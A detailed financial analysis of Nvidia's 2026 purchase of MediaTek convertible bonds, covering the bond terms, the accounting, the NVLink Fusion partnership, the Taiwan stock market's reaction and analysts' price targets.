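Clifford Chance describes convertibles as "a materially cheaper form" of finance for public companies. They will be cheaper for MediaTek only if its share price does not rise too far. MediaTek saves $156 million a year compared with a 4% loan. If it reinvested those savings at 4%, it would be $840 million better off by 2031.

In return, MediaTek has agreed to sell up to 27.4 million shares at NT$4,513.75, regardless of their market price at the time. If the price reaches NT$6,000, it will hand over shares worth $5.18 billion to settle a debt of $3.9 billion. The $1.28 billion difference is about $440 million more than the interest MediaTek saves. At NT$10,000, the shares would be worth $8.64 billion, and MediaTek would be $3.9 billion worse off than with an ordinary loan. MediaTek and Nvidia have the same break-even price, NT$5,492, because one side's gain on the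 bonds is the other's loss.

Existing shareholders could easily bear that loss. At NT$10,000 their own shares would be worth about NT$16 trillion, and selling the new shares below the market price would have cost them less than 1% of that. MediaTek would also have sold the bonds' shares to new buyers at a price it was happy with in August 2026, though it would not accept that price in 2031.

MediaTek could have sold new shares immediately instead of issuing convertible bonds. WT Microelectronics did both on 1 September, raising $435 million from shares and $500 million from convertibles. At NT$3,925 a share, MediaTek would have needed to sell 31.5 million shares to raise $3.9 billion, 15% more than the bonds can convert into. It would probably have needed to sell even more, because companies usually sell large blocks of new shares at a discount.

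If MediaTek's share price rises sharply, the bonds will leave its existing shareholders with more of the gains than a share sale would have. But MediaTek would never have had to repay money raised by selling shares. With the bonds, it will have to repay $3.9 billion in 2031 if its share price is weak, and that debt could fall due at a bad time.

### How the bonds appear in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia bought the bonds in its fiscal third quarter, which ran from late July to 25 October 2026. The quarterly report (Form 10-Q) that NVIDIA (2026) filed for the previous quarter covers the period to 26 July, five weeks before the deal. The first results to include the purchase came out on 17 November. Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion, and its headline figures gave no separate amount for the MediaTek bonds.

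The purchase is small for Nvidia. It equals about five days of its profit in that quarter and an eighth of what it spent on dividends and share buybacks. Nvidia could include the bonds in a much larger total for investments without misrepresenting its finances.

American accounting rules normally require a company to report convertible bonds like these at fair value, an estimate of what they would sell for. Depending on how Nvidia classifies the bonds, changes in that estimate may go into its quarterly profit or into a separate part of shareholders' equity until it sells them. The rules may also require Nvidia to value the right to convert separately and include any gains or losses on that right in its profit.

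Nvidia can therefore report a gain on the bonds years before it converts any of them. When MediaTek's shares rose to NT$4,315 on 1 September, the right to convert gained $170 million to $200 million in value under the Black–Scholes assumptions above, or about 0.3% of Nvidia's quarterly profit.

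## What conditions are attached to the money

On the day it announced the investment, Nvidia also announced an agreement under which MediaTek will offer NVLink Fusion to its customers. Nothing the companies have published makes either one depend on the other, though they probably negotiated the two together, and several news reports treated them as a single deal. Nvidia may care more about the agreement, because any gain on the bonds would be small compared with its profits.

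### The bonds, the press release and the interviews

Under the bond terms that TrendForce and 황 reported, MediaTek must repay the money in 2031, or issue shares if the holder converts. Those terms do not mention NVLink Fusion. A clause about it would be odd, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, holds the same bonds as Nvidia and would also have had the right to enforce it. Such a condition would fit better in a private contract between Nvidia and MediaTek.

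The joint press release from Nvidia and MediaTek includes promises about technology, such as that MediaTek "will adopt" NVLink Fusion "as part of the expanded collaboration". Two paragraphs later, it adds that Nvidia "has also invested" $3.5 billion, with no phrase such as "in return for" linking the investment to the promises.

The promise to adopt the platform has no date, and MediaTek's legal notice at the end of the release "makes no representation, warranty, or assurance" that the collaboration will reach any objective or milestone. Such notices are routine, but this one means investors cannot hold MediaTek to a schedule.

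Journalists linked the investment to the technology more closely than the companies did. Rooprai wrote that the deal "includes" the adoption of NVLink Fusion. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA and Mediatek Ink $3.5B Investment Deal, Accelerate NVLink Fusion Adoption* said MediaTek was adopting the platform "in turn". These are reasonable summaries of a joint announcement, but they are not evidence of a contractual link.

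*Jensen Huang Says the $3.5 Billion MediaTek Deal Is Not Circular* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes MediaTek's chief executive, Tsai, as saying in a Bloomberg interview that the key was "really the collaboration agreements that we have built and expanded with NVIDIA". So the companies probably have unpublished agreements besides the bonds. Some may be unwritten. In 2025 Tsai told DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, that he and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, divided up work through "handshake agreements after dinner".

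Huang called the partnership "a decade long", which is twice the life of the bonds. If it lasts that long, Nvidia will spend the second half either as a MediaTek shareholder or with no money in the company. His remark describes a plan and does not oblige either company to carry it out.

There is also some evidence that MediaTek did not need the money to join Nvidia's platform. When NVIDIA (2025) launched NVLink Fusion in May 2025, it named MediaTek among the first adopters, along with Marvell, the Taiwanese chip designer Alchip and three others, and said all six already offered design services. MediaTek had signed up 15 months before the loan. The August agreement covers a newer version of the platform, and the loan may have secured a stronger commitment to it, such as more engineers or a higher priority, though neither company has said so.

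### What a customer gets and what it still designs

A large AI model does not fit on one chip, so dozens of processors in a rack have to exchange results constantly. NVLink lets them do this fast enough to work almost like a single machine. A company that designs its own AI chip also needs such a network, and building one can take as much specialist engineering as the chip itself.

Under the agreement, the customer brings MediaTek a design for the circuits that carry out the chip's AI calculations. Nvidia supplies the technology for three other parts of the chip.

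- The NVLink Fusion chiplet connects the chip to the NVLink network, through either electrical or optical links.
- NVLink-C2C is a short-range link between neighboring chips. It can join the custom chip to an Nvidia central processor or to other custom chips.
- NVHBM is Nvidia's version of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked beside the processor.

According to ServeTheHome, the chiplet attaches to the customer's silicon through UCIe, an open standard for joining chiplets. It says Nvidia supplies the chiplet's central components as a "black box", so the customer can build NVLink into its product but does not receive the design and cannot change it. *Nvidia–MediaTek Deepen AI Platform Collaboration*, an analysis on the IEEE Communications Society's blog, puts the chiplet's capacity at up to about 1.8 terabytes per second, the figure Nvidia gave in 2025 for each GPU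 in its racks at the time.

MediaTek has already worked with NVLink-C2C on the GB10, where it connects MediaTek's part of the chip to Nvidia's GPU. NVHBM is newer and changes where the memory controller sits. This circuit, which manages memory reads and writes, is usually on the processor. NVHBM moves it into the bottom layer of the memory stack, which leaves more room on the processor for computing.

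MediaTek then has to turn the parts into a product that a factory can mass-produce. The customer can adjust the memory, connections, packaging and power use to suit its own work. It can rely on Nvidia and MediaTek for packaging, manufacturing and the rack. The companies do not offer software for programming the chip, so that would presumably remain the customer's job.

The rest of the agreement covers PCs and cars, where the companies mostly promise to continue their existing work. ServeTheHome reports that MediaTek did most of the development of the GB10, including the processor cores and the memory controller. It takes the August announcement as confirmation that Nvidia will not bring the successors in-house, and notes that an Nvidia roadmap running to 2030 includes two more generations. The release gives no volumes for these chips. In cars, MediaTek's Dimensity Auto chips will continue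 to run the screens and graphics in the cabin and can work alongside Drive AGX, Nvidia's computer for automated driving. Nvidia has some influence over MediaTek even without a clause in the bond, because it can choose another partner for later PC chips if MediaTek disappoints it.

### Conditions the companies have not disclosed

The joint release and the press reports on the bonds do not mention any of these conditions:

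- an exclusive arrangement in either direction
- a minimum number of chiplets or other Nvidia parts that MediaTek or its customers must buy
- revenue or production targets that MediaTek must meet
- a seat on MediaTek's board for Nvidia
- limits on MediaTek's work with competing links between chips
- limits on MediaTek's work on Google's TPUs

Nvidia has not given MediaTek exclusive rights to NVLink Fusion, since Marvell and Alchip also offer it. A board seat for Nvidia would be unusual because its bonds carry no votes. A limit on MediaTek's TPU work would be the most surprising condition, because MediaTek would be giving up part of its main AI chip business for a loan it could probably have found elsewhere.

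Whether MediaTek may use competing links is harder to judge. The main alternatives are UALink, an open standard that several of Nvidia's competitors and customers developed together, and Broadcom's Scale-Up Ethernet. According to 三立新聞網's *黃仁勳、蔡力行同台受訪秀兄弟情！相識25年 砸1107億合作「十年藍圖」* (2026), Tsai said in the Bloomberg interview that demand for AI was varied and that MediaTek would keep investing in custom chips, its own interconnect designs and advanced packaging. MediaTek would have little reason to spend money on interconnects if it had promised to use only Nvidia's. But a chip with an NVLink chiplet still needs other connections, so Tsai's remark does not rule out a narrower promise, such as one to avoid UALink.

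### Which customers have committed

Tsai and Huang both said that customers were interested. *快訊／聯發科「富爸爸」輝達千億加持 漲停委買逾2.6萬張* (高, 2026) reports that Tsai said MediaTek had approached some customers and was developing the market with Nvidia for some projects. Huang said that some customers had already committed to using NVLink Fusion and that customer demand was the main reason for the cooperation.

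Joint market development probably means that the two companies approach a customer together and share the work of winning the order. Nvidia's name would help MediaTek, which is new to this business. The arrangement could also make some customers uneasy, because a cloud company that wants its own chip in order to buy fewer Nvidia GPUs may not want to share its plans with Nvidia.

Huang's remark could be true even if MediaTek had not yet won any orders for the platform. In 高's account, Huang did not name the customers or say that they would use MediaTek to design their chips. Amazon may well be one of them. IEEE ComSoc reports that Amazon's cloud division has already integrated its Trainium4 chip with NVLink Fusion, and TrendForce cites a Bloomberg report that Amazon agreed to use Nvidia's links with its own chips.

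### What Alphabet's participation suggests

Alphabet lent MediaTek money in the same issue, and its purchase is the best public sign that MediaTek remains free to work for Nvidia's competitors. Google depends on MediaTek for part of its TPU program, and TPUs compete with Nvidia's GPUs. If Google had expected Nvidia to gain control of MediaTek or learn Google's chip designs, it would have had good reason not to invest, or to move its work elsewhere.

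Alphabet's bond purchase does not show that Google has any protection, because Alphabet bought only a small part of the issue, could easily absorb the loss, and gets no say over how MediaTek works with Nvidia. Any rules on keeping TPU designs away from engineers on Nvidia projects would be in Google's contracts with MediaTek. 蘇 (2026), in *輝達買誰誰就漲！分析師點出背後玄機*, noted on 1 September that investors were still waiting to see whether Google would sign a long-term agreement with MediaTek.

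Google does not rely on MediaTek alone for the TPU. In August 2026, Marvell disclosed a large TPU-related agreement with Google. Nvidia had invested $2 billion in Marvell five months earlier, so both of these TPU partners have taken money from Nvidia, and Google apparently finds that acceptable.

### How other deals set conditions

Nvidia's investment in Marvell is the closest parallel. Marvell (2026) announced on 31 March that it would supply custom AI chips and networking compatible with NVLink Fusion, while Nvidia would supply central processors, network equipment and the NVLink links. The release mentions the money in one sentence: "In addition, NVIDIA has invested $2 billion in Marvell." It gives no targets or minimum purchases. Nvidia had named both Marvell and MediaTek as early adopters of NVLink Fusion in May 2025. In both cases, a company that already offered the platform agreed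 to do more with it and received money from Nvidia at the same time.

In 2025 Nvidia invested about $5 billion in Intel, buying new shares at a fixed price. The purchase needed regulators' approval. That kind of condition determines whether the purchase goes ahead, but doesn't affect how the companies do business afterward.

Google's agreement with Marvell includes a commercial condition in the investment itself. Marvell gave Google warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) for up to 58.97 million shares. According to TrendForce, most of them vest, or become usable, in 240 equal steps through Marvell's 2033 fiscal year, with each step tied to $500 million of revenue from custom products. Reaching every step would require $120 billion of revenue.

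Each step lets Google buy at most about 246,000 shares. If the revenue reached $10 billion, 20 of the 240 steps would vest, and Google could buy at most 4.9 million shares. Without the revenue, those warrants would not vest.

| Deal | What the investor receives | Published condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Intel, 2025 | About $5 billion of shares | Regulators' approval |
| Nvidia and Marvell, March 2026 | $2 billion of shares | None in the announcement |
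| Google and Marvell, August 2026 | Warrants for up to 58.97 million shares | Most vest as revenue grows |
| Nvidia and MediaTek, August 2026 | $3.5 billion of convertible bonds | No commercial condition reported |

Under the reported terms, Nvidia may convert all of its bonds even if MediaTek never sells an NVLink Fusion chip. MediaTek could have copied the Google agreement by letting Nvidia convert a tenth of the bonds for each $1 billion of sales of those chips. Instead, Nvidia's gain depends on MediaTek's share price, whatever makes it rise. If strong sales of Google's TPUs cause MediaTek's shares to double, Nvidia will profit on its bonds from the success of a rival to its own GPUs.

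Amazon's agreement with Nvidia, which TrendForce also describes, sets a quantity instead. Amazon committed to deploying another 2 million Nvidia components and to using Nvidia's links with its own chips. MediaTek has announced no comparable number, which makes sense because it designs chips for others and cannot promise what its customers will buy.

### More choice for customers, or more dependence on Nvidia

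NVLink Fusion would most help a company that wants its own AI chip but has never built a rack of them. A Reuters report carried by TechCentral, a South African news site, stressed the savings in time and engineering cost. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia pours $3.5 billion into MediaTek* similarly says the agreement lets MediaTek design chips for racks that Nvidia has already developed. On this view, the agreement gives customers more choice, because before NVLink Fusion anyone who wanted Nvidia's network had to take its GPUs too.

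Google probably has the least to gain, because it already connects its TPUs with its own network. The more likely customers are AI developers and smaller cloud companies that want a custom chip's lower running costs without the expense of developing everything around it.

Nvidia is helping them so it can keep selling the links, networking and racks even when it loses the GPU sale. Tom's Hardware adds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are all developing AI chips, partly to depend less on expensive GPUs, and that Nvidia may not be able to stop them.

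IEEE ComSoc is more critical, arguing that customers and chip partners give up their "architectural independence" and that the bonds and the NVLink Fusion agreement together "effectively bind" MediaTek to Nvidia. It adds that Nvidia wants its own network to be the gateway that custom chips must pass through. It also worries about concentration, because Marvell and MediaTek would both build on the same Nvidia foundation. A customer could make them compete on price for the design work but would get Nvidia's chiplet from either company.

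The bond part of this argument is weak. MediaTek can settle the bonds in cash or shares, so they do not oblige it to design anything, and it already had plenty of cash when it borrowed. The technical part is stronger. IEEE ComSoc considers NVLink essentially the only mature network of its kind in production, and judges that UALink and Broadcom's system still lack some of its abilities, including its method of sharing memory between processors. While that is true, a customer that leaves NVLink has to accept a less capable network or pay to develop a comparable one.

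Leaving also becomes harder the more of the platform a customer uses. UCIe is an open standard, so a computing part designed for the NVLink chiplet could in principle work with a different connecting chiplet in the next generation. A customer that also used NVHBM, Nvidia's central processors and Nvidia's racks would have to replace far more. The companies have not explained whether customers can choose individual parts or what each one costs. They promise that customers' systems can "evolve alongside future NVIDIA architectures", which offers an upgrade path but ties the customer's timetable to Nvidia's.

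A cautious customer could ask MediaTek for a design that accepts either an NVLink chiplet or a UALink one. The customer would pay more for the extra engineering but could then bargain with Nvidia over the price of the chiplet. MediaTek has the skills to take such an order, but whether it is free to do so depends on agreements with Nvidia that the companies have kept private.

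## How the Taiwan stock market responded

MediaTek announced the bonds after the market closed on Monday 31 August, so Taiwanese investors could first trade on the news on Tuesday morning. The shares opened at NT$4,315, up NT$390 (9.94%), which was the most they could rise that day. Taiwan's stock exchange limits a share's daily rise or fall to 10%. A 10% rise would have taken MediaTek to NT$4,317.50, but shares at that price trade in steps of NT$5.

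Twenty minutes after the opening, buy orders for 26,903 lots were waiting, 高 reported. At 1,000 shares a lot, that is almost 27 million shares, worth about $3.7 billion. This is four times the usual daily volume and slightly more shares than Nvidia would get by converting all its bonds. The orders probably overstated demand, because investors who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they want.

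The Taiex, Taiwan's main share index, rose 820.25 points, or 1.78%, to close at 46,948.72 (黃, *台股「九月開門紅」漲820點逼近47K！聯發科、緯穎雙漲停 三大法人掃貨561億*, 2026). It was the highest close in two months, and dealers credited investors' enthusiasm for the Nvidia deal (Focus Taiwan, *Taiex soars to 2-month closing high on Nvidia-MediaTek deal*, 2026). Two smaller chip designers, ASIX and eMemory, also hit their upper daily price limits that morning (三立新聞網, *乾爹闊氣！黃仁勳砸35億鎂注資「發哥」亮燈漲停 IC設計族群開香檳慶祝*).

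Institutional investors bought NT$56.1 billion more of Taiwanese shares that day than they sold. This total covers the whole market and combines foreign investors, domestic funds and securities dealers, so it is weak evidence about who wanted MediaTek shares. Two days later, the same groups sold NT$63.7 billion more than they bought, according to 自由時報's *三大法人殺637億！「這檔」卻狂買1.74萬張 33萬股東爽翻* (2026).

### Subtracting the market's own rise

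MediaTek's shares rose 9.94% on 1 September, but they would probably have risen a little without the deal, because most large shares did. The simplest correction is to subtract the Taiex's 1.78% rise, which leaves about 8.2 percentage points. This understates MediaTek's gain relative to the rest of the market, because MediaTek is a large part of the Taiex and its own rise lifted the index.

By a rough calculation, MediaTek accounted for nearly a quarter of the Taiex's gain on 1 September. All the shares in the market were worth NT$134.26 trillion on 4 December, when the index stood at 40,963, according to 三立新聞網's *台股成績單出爐！被傳產耽誤的AI材料卡C位 上漲16.28%超強*, so one index point equals about NT$3.3 billion. MediaTek's market value rose by NT$626 billion on 1 September, enough to lift the index by about 190 points. The rest of the market rose by only about 1.4%, 8.5 percentage points less than MediaTek.

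Even that figure may be slightly too low, since the deal also helped other chip shares, though it is unclear by how much. TSMC alone added 301 points to the index, according to 卡優新聞網's *今日台股》輝達助攻！聯發科股價強攻漲停 台股漲820點、收今日最高點46948點* (2026), which also lists reasons for buying unrelated to MediaTek. For example, makers of electronic components rose on signs of higher prices, and shipping companies rose after the United States and Iran resumed fighting. The Taiwanese market rose even though the fighting had also pushed up oil prices and made investors more worried about American interest rates.

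### The effect of the daily price limit

MediaTek was not among the five most heavily traded shares by value on 1 September, even though it was the biggest story of the day. Most shareholders evidently chose not to sell at NT$4,315, presumably because they expected a better price later. Many people wanted to buy at that price and few would sell, which means it was too low, so the 9.94% rise is a minimum estimate of the response.

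The usual remedy is to wait until the shares trade freely and measure the rise from there. A second limit rise would have taken MediaTek to NT$4,745 on 2 September, but the wider market turned down. The Taiex lost nearly all its gain that day, and on 3 September it closed at 45,857.66, below its level before the deal. It recovered to 47,326.27 by 7 September, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares close up 1.67%* (2026).

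MediaTek's shares were trading freely by 21 September at the latest. They rose 6.37% that day to NT$5,010, well short of the limit, and investors traded NT$47 billion of them, the most for any company (三立新聞網's *收盤／台股大漲538點！「發哥」狂飆天價站上5000大關 爆470億成交巨量*). This implies a close of about NT$4,710 on 18 September, the previous trading day, which was 20% above the price before the deal. The Taiex had gained 2.3% over the same period.

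MediaTek's shares had beaten the market by about 8 percentage points after one day and by nearly 18 after two and a half weeks. The one-day figure leaves out any response delayed by the daily price limit, while the later one also reflects other news about MediaTek. The deal's effect on the shares in September was probably somewhere between the two.

### Why a $3.5 billion loan added $20 billion

MediaTek has 1,605 million shares, so a rise of NT$390 per share added NT$626 billion, or about $20 billion, to its market value. That is more than five times what Nvidia lent. After adjusting for the rise in the rest of the market, the gain was about $17 billion.

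The cash cannot explain the market's response, because borrowing $3.5 billion raises a company's cash and debt by the same amount. MediaTek saves interest, but the conversion right it gave in return was worth at least as much under the Black–Scholes assumptions used earlier. For existing shareholders, the loan itself was therefore roughly neutral or slightly costly.

Investors were therefore paying for business they expected MediaTek to win. Before the deal, the shares cost about 15 times the earnings per share that KGI forecast for 2028. At the same multiple, a rise of NT$390 would require about NT$26 more in annual earnings per share, or $1.3 billion for the whole company. If MediaTek kept 15% of its revenue from custom AI chips as profit, which is only an assumption, it would need about $9 billion of extra sales a year.

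New orders of $9 billion were a lot to expect from a platform for which MediaTek had not named a customer, when its 2027 target for all custom AI chips was $12 billion to $16 billion. But investors may simply have become more confident that MediaTek would meet its existing targets. Ji Weiming (紀緯明), a Taiwanese analyst quoted by 蘇, argued both that the backing of Nvidia and Google secured MediaTek's existing cloud orders and that NVLink Fusion made it more likely to win a second and third large cloud customer.

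MediaTek named Nvidia and Alphabet as buyers on the same evening, so the share price cannot show which backer mattered more to investors. Those who cared mainly about Google's TPU orders had a reason to buy apart from Nvidia's investment.

Nvidia's investment record may also have attracted buyers. 蘇 points out that the shares of Intel and Marvell both rose markedly after Nvidia invested in them. Two examples from a period of great enthusiasm for AI are weak evidence of a pattern, but traders who believed in it had a reason to buy MediaTek without studying the deal.

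### What investors already expected

Hopes for custom AI chips had been moving MediaTek's shares for months. On 9 June they rose by the daily limit after reports that the company had won a large Google order, taking market share from Broadcom, according to *焦點股》聯發科：滿血復活！ 強勢亮燈漲停* (卓, 2026). The article also mentions MediaTek's work with Nvidia on AI PCs. Investors had therefore priced in MediaTek's chip design for Google and its cooperation with Nvidia well before August. The new information was the size of Nvidia's commitment and MediaTek's plan to offer NVLink Fusion.

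AI shares in general were also doing well just before the deal. The Taiex rose by more than 600 points on 26 August as investors looked forward to Nvidia's quarterly results (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares end sharply higher ahead of Nvidia's results* (2026)). MediaTek was weaker, falling below NT$4,000 on the last trading day of August to close at NT$3,925, 15% below its high for the year. Its share price recovered more than half of that fall when it jumped on 1 September, but did not set a record.

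### The share price from September to December

MediaTek's shares had risen above the conversion price of NT$4,513.75 by 18 September, but were well below it again by the end of October.

| Date in 2026 | MediaTek share price | Further rise needed to reach NT$4,513.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August | NT$3,925 | 15.0% |
| 1 September | NT$4,315 | 4.6% |
| 21 September | NT$5,010 | none |
| 22 September, day's high | NT$5,480 | none |
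| 3 November, midday | NT$3,720 | 21.3% |
| 13 November, early trading | NT$4,235 | 6.6% |
| 20 November | NT$3,350 | 34.7% |
| 23 November | NT$3,685 | 22.5% |
| 2 December | NT$3,925 | 15.0% |
| 3 December | NT$3,995 | 13.0% |

MediaTek's shares reached their September peak of NT$5,480 on 22 September, when the Taiex also jumped by nearly 900 points to a record before losing most of that gain as investors took profits, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex closes slightly higher after surging to record intraday high* (2026). At that price, the shares Nvidia could get for its bonds were worth about $4.25 billion, $750 million more than it had lent. But Nvidia could not convert the bonds for at least another two months, and by then its paper gain had disappeared.

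MediaTek's shares fell below NT$4,000 on 30 October, the day it presented its third-quarter results, even though its revenue had beaten expectations. 三立新聞網's *魏哲家曾盼台積電追上「它」！聯發科法說當日重挫 網笑CC金口成真* attributes the fall to a sharp drop in American shares and doubts about yields (the proportion of finished chips that work) in advanced packaging. The packaging doubts apply directly to the custom AI chips that investors had been keen on in September.

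Four days later the shares were at NT$3,720, 32% below their peak and lower than before the deal. *聯發科近一個多月跌掉32% 蔡力行罕見喊買自家股票* (黃, 2026) reports that MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, took the unusual step of encouraging people to buy them. Tsai told an audience in Taiwan that long-term investors needed patience. He cited the bond purchases by Nvidia and Google, which investors had already known about for two months, as a sign of confidence in MediaTek's technology.

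MediaTek's shares jumped again after Jensen Huang suddenly resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, even though MediaTek had just borrowed from Nvidia. Nvidia's shares fell, and MediaTek opened the next morning at its upper limit of NT$4,235. 黃 (2026) explains in *輝達摔跤、ASIC股「撿到槍」 聯發科開盤一字鎖漲停、這檔有望攻9,000元關卡* that investors expected cloud companies to depend less on a single GPU supplier and to order more custom chips. Other Taiwanese designers of such chips, including Global Unichip and Alchip, also rose to their limits. Investors evidently still saw MediaTek as both an alternative to Nvidia and its partner.

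The gain did not last, because Taiwanese shares fell heavily later in November. By 20 November, MediaTek was 39% below its September high. It rose by the daily limit again on the next trading day. 三立新聞網 attributed this partly to the government's stabilization fund, which buys shares when the market is in trouble and had lifted Taiwanese shares in general. It also cited a report by the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo that Google was increasing its TPU orders from MediaTek. The TPU work began before Nvidia's loan, so the deal had little to do with that rise.

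MediaTek was again among the shares at the daily price limit on 1 December, according to 三立新聞網. It closed at NT$3,995 on 3 December, up NT$70, according to 卡優新聞網's *今日台股》台積電開低走高！終場上漲5元 台股上漲791點、資安股掀漲停潮* (2026). It therefore closed at NT$3,925 on 2 December, the same price as on the day it sold the bonds.

MediaTek's shares did better than the market between those two dates. The Taiex closed at 41,252.01 on 2 December (三立新聞網's *台股收盤／台積電漲30元！台股上下狂震1771點收跌288點 櫃買重挫2.06%*), 10.6% lower than on 31 August, and Delta Electronics, a large maker of power equipment, lost 39% over the same period. TSMC, the other leading Taiwanese chip company, lost only 4%, so MediaTek's advantage over it was much smaller. None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of the deal, because there was so much other news in those three months.

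The market was still unsettled shortly before the conversion period's probable start on 9 December. The Taiex fell 2.57% on 4 December, after American legislators had questioned Huang, who had returned as Nvidia's chief executive, about chip smuggling to China and other matters (余, 2026, *台股跌 1,079.63 點，收 40,963.46 點，三大法人賣超 411.47 億元*). The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies listed in the United States, ended that day about 36% below its June high (黃, 2026, *費半週線仍收紅 日月光ADR週漲9%*).

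At a share price of NT$3,995, Nvidia's bonds would convert into MediaTek shares worth about $3.1 billion. That is $400 million less than Nvidia lent, so it had no reason to convert on the first possible day.

### Funds that hold MediaTek

Investors who could not buy MediaTek at the daily price limit could still buy exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold many stocks and trade like a single stock. More than 60 Taiwanese ETFs held MediaTek, according to 三立新聞網's *輝達重金結盟聯發科！「10檔」跟著發哥一起發*. Of the ten with the largest positions in MediaTek, eight had beaten the market, including dividends.

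Those are returns on the funds' existing holdings, and they can rise without new money coming in. A single stock also has a modest effect on a fund's return. A fund with 10% of its assets in MediaTek would have gained about 1% from the stock's rise by the daily limit on 1 September.

ETFs traded heavily that day, taking the top six places by number of units traded. Two of the top four were leveraged funds, which aim for twice the market's daily movement. Their popularity shows that many people wanted to bet on Taiwanese shares in general. It is poor evidence that money flowed into MediaTek, because buying existing ETF units only transfers them from one investor to another.

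### Advice to wait for a lower price

Ji was very optimistic about MediaTek's profits but advised investors to wait for the price to fall back before buying. Another commentator, Guo Zherong (郭哲榮), thought the shares could reach NT$5,000 in the long term, according to 唐 in *輝達砸千億認購9成！聯發科漲停4315元還能追嗎*.

MediaTek's shares reached Guo's figure of NT$5,000 within three weeks but were back below NT$4,000 by the end of October. By 3 December, an investor who had managed to buy at NT$4,315 on 1 September was down 7%, while one who had followed Ji's advice and bought at NT$3,720 on 3 November was up 7%.

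Waiting was hard because 蘇's article gives no price at which Ji would buy, and the shares first climbed 27% above the limit price. An investor who bought at NT$3,720 was then down a tenth in less than three weeks before the shares recovered.

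## What analysts said about MediaTek's prospects

Analysts were already very optimistic about MediaTek before it sold the bonds. In its *2Q26 results preview*, published on 23 July 2026, the broker KGI kept its "Outperform" rating, which means it expected the shares to beat the market. It also kept its 12-month target price of NT$6,150, 59% above the share price that day.

### KGI's forecast before the deal

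KGI set its target at 25 times its forecast of MediaTek's 2028 earnings per share, NT$246.60. It called 25 the peak price-earnings multiple (share price divided by annual earnings per share) for the industry's cycle. The target therefore depended on earnings per share rising from NT$66.16 in 2025 to nearly four times that, and on investors valuing the shares at a high multiple of those earnings.

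Custom AI chips accounted for most of the growth. KGI expected $50 billion of revenue from them in 2028, or 67% of MediaTek's sales. Its forecast included two Google TPU projects, code-named Zebrafish and Humufish, and one project for SpaceX. KGI expected MediaTek to ship 4 million Humufish chips in 2028, at least three times the price of the previous generation, and to split Google's business equally with Broadcom that year.

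Other analysts had similar hopes. Five days before the deal, *MediaTek's AI ASICs growth to offset smartphone weakness* (Ansari, 2026) reported the consensus (the average of analysts' forecasts) for MediaTek's AI chip revenue as NT$69.9 billion in 2026, NT$535 billion in 2027 and NT$1.4 trillion in 2028. At NT$31.7 to the dollar, the 2027 figure is about $17 billion, already above the top of MediaTek's own target range.

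Analysts disagreed mainly about costs. KGI's revenue forecast for 2028 was 26% above the consensus, but its earnings forecast was 3% below. KGI expected operating costs, mostly research and development, to reach NT$618 billion that year, compared with about NT$348 billion implied by the consensus figures.

### Ratings and targets after 31 August

| Broker | Date reported in 2026 | Rating | Target price | Change |
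|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed broker | 3 November | Increase holdings | NT$6,250 | Target raised |
| Unnamed broker | 13 November | Strong buy | NT$5,980 | Target raised |
| Several foreign brokers | 2 September | Buy | Up to NT$10,000 | Ratings repeated |
| Unnamed broker | 21 October | Increase holdings | NT$5,500 | Rating repeated |
| Morgan Stanley | 23 November | Overweight | NT$6,188 | Rating repeated |
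| Citi | 26 October | Not reported | NT$6,800 | Not reported |
| Goldman Sachs | 4 September | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Both clear increases in analysts' price targets for MediaTek came after its results on 30 October, two months after the deal. The NT$5,980 target first appeared on 2 November in *全球AI科技股殺聲隆隆！擁ASIC利多的它逆勢大漲155元 成台股最強防線*, from the news site SETN (三立新聞網), and again on 13 November, with a "strong buy" rating, in SETN's *蔡力行喊多買自家股票！ 聯發科晶片爆發投顧目標價喊破這價*. SETN's *明年EPS上看150元！「這大廠」受惠AI ASIC商機爆發 目標價至6250元* gives the higher target, NT$6,250. That target may come from the same broker as the NT$5,500 target in SETN's *法說關鍵期！短線產能有雜音 法人力挺聯發科目標價5,500*, because the two articles give the same rating.

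Immediately after the deal, 廖 (2026) reported in *黃仁勳點讚蔡力行 內外資全衝聯發科* that several foreign brokers had repeated their buy ratings and that the highest price target was NT$10,000. A repeated rating shows that a broker still likes the shares, but it is weak evidence that the deal changed the broker's view.

In a note of 1 September, KGI forecast that MediaTek would earn NT$264.49 a share in 2028, 7% more than it had forecast in July. Some of that increase may reflect the second-quarter results and the higher market-share target that MediaTek announced on 31 July.

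Citi published its price target just before the third-quarter results, according to SETN's *訂單奔2029年！外資點名「這IC大廠」卡位TPU v10大單 目標價至6800元*. The bank expected MediaTek to work on a later TPU, the v10, and to have orders beyond 2029. Morgan Stanley also expected another TPU project and made MediaTek its top pick among chip companies, according to SETN's *拿下Google新TPU專案！「這ASIC三雄之首」旺到2031年 目標價至6188元*. If the shares reached Morgan Stanley's target, Nvidia could convert its bonds into shares worth about $4.8 billion.

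These targets are a small sample and are probably more optimistic than analysts' forecasts overall. MediaTek's investor relations page lists 19 firms whose analysts cover the company, and journalists have good reason to report the most striking forecasts.

### How analysts could reach NT$10,000

The highest targets depend on forecasts of MediaTek's 2028 earnings. SETN's *外資估聯發科挑戰1萬元？* reported forecasts of NT$300 a share from Morgan Stanley and NT$427 from Goldman Sachs, and attributed the optimism to growth in custom chips and in the number of cloud customers. The table divides three share prices by those forecasts and by KGI's July figure.

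| Share price | KGI: NT$246.60 | Morgan Stanley: NT$300 | Goldman Sachs: NT$427 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NT$4,315, the close on 1 September | 17.5 times | 14.4 times | 10.1 times |
| NT$6,150, KGI's target | 24.9 times | 20.5 times | 14.4 times |
| NT$10,000, the highest target | 40.6 times | 33.3 times | 23.4 times |

KGI used a multiple of 25 times earnings. A share price of NT$10,000 would be slightly less than 25 times Goldman's earnings forecast but 33 times Morgan Stanley's, well above KGI's peak multiple. Morgan Stanley was much more cautious, with a November target of only about 21 times the earnings it forecast in September.

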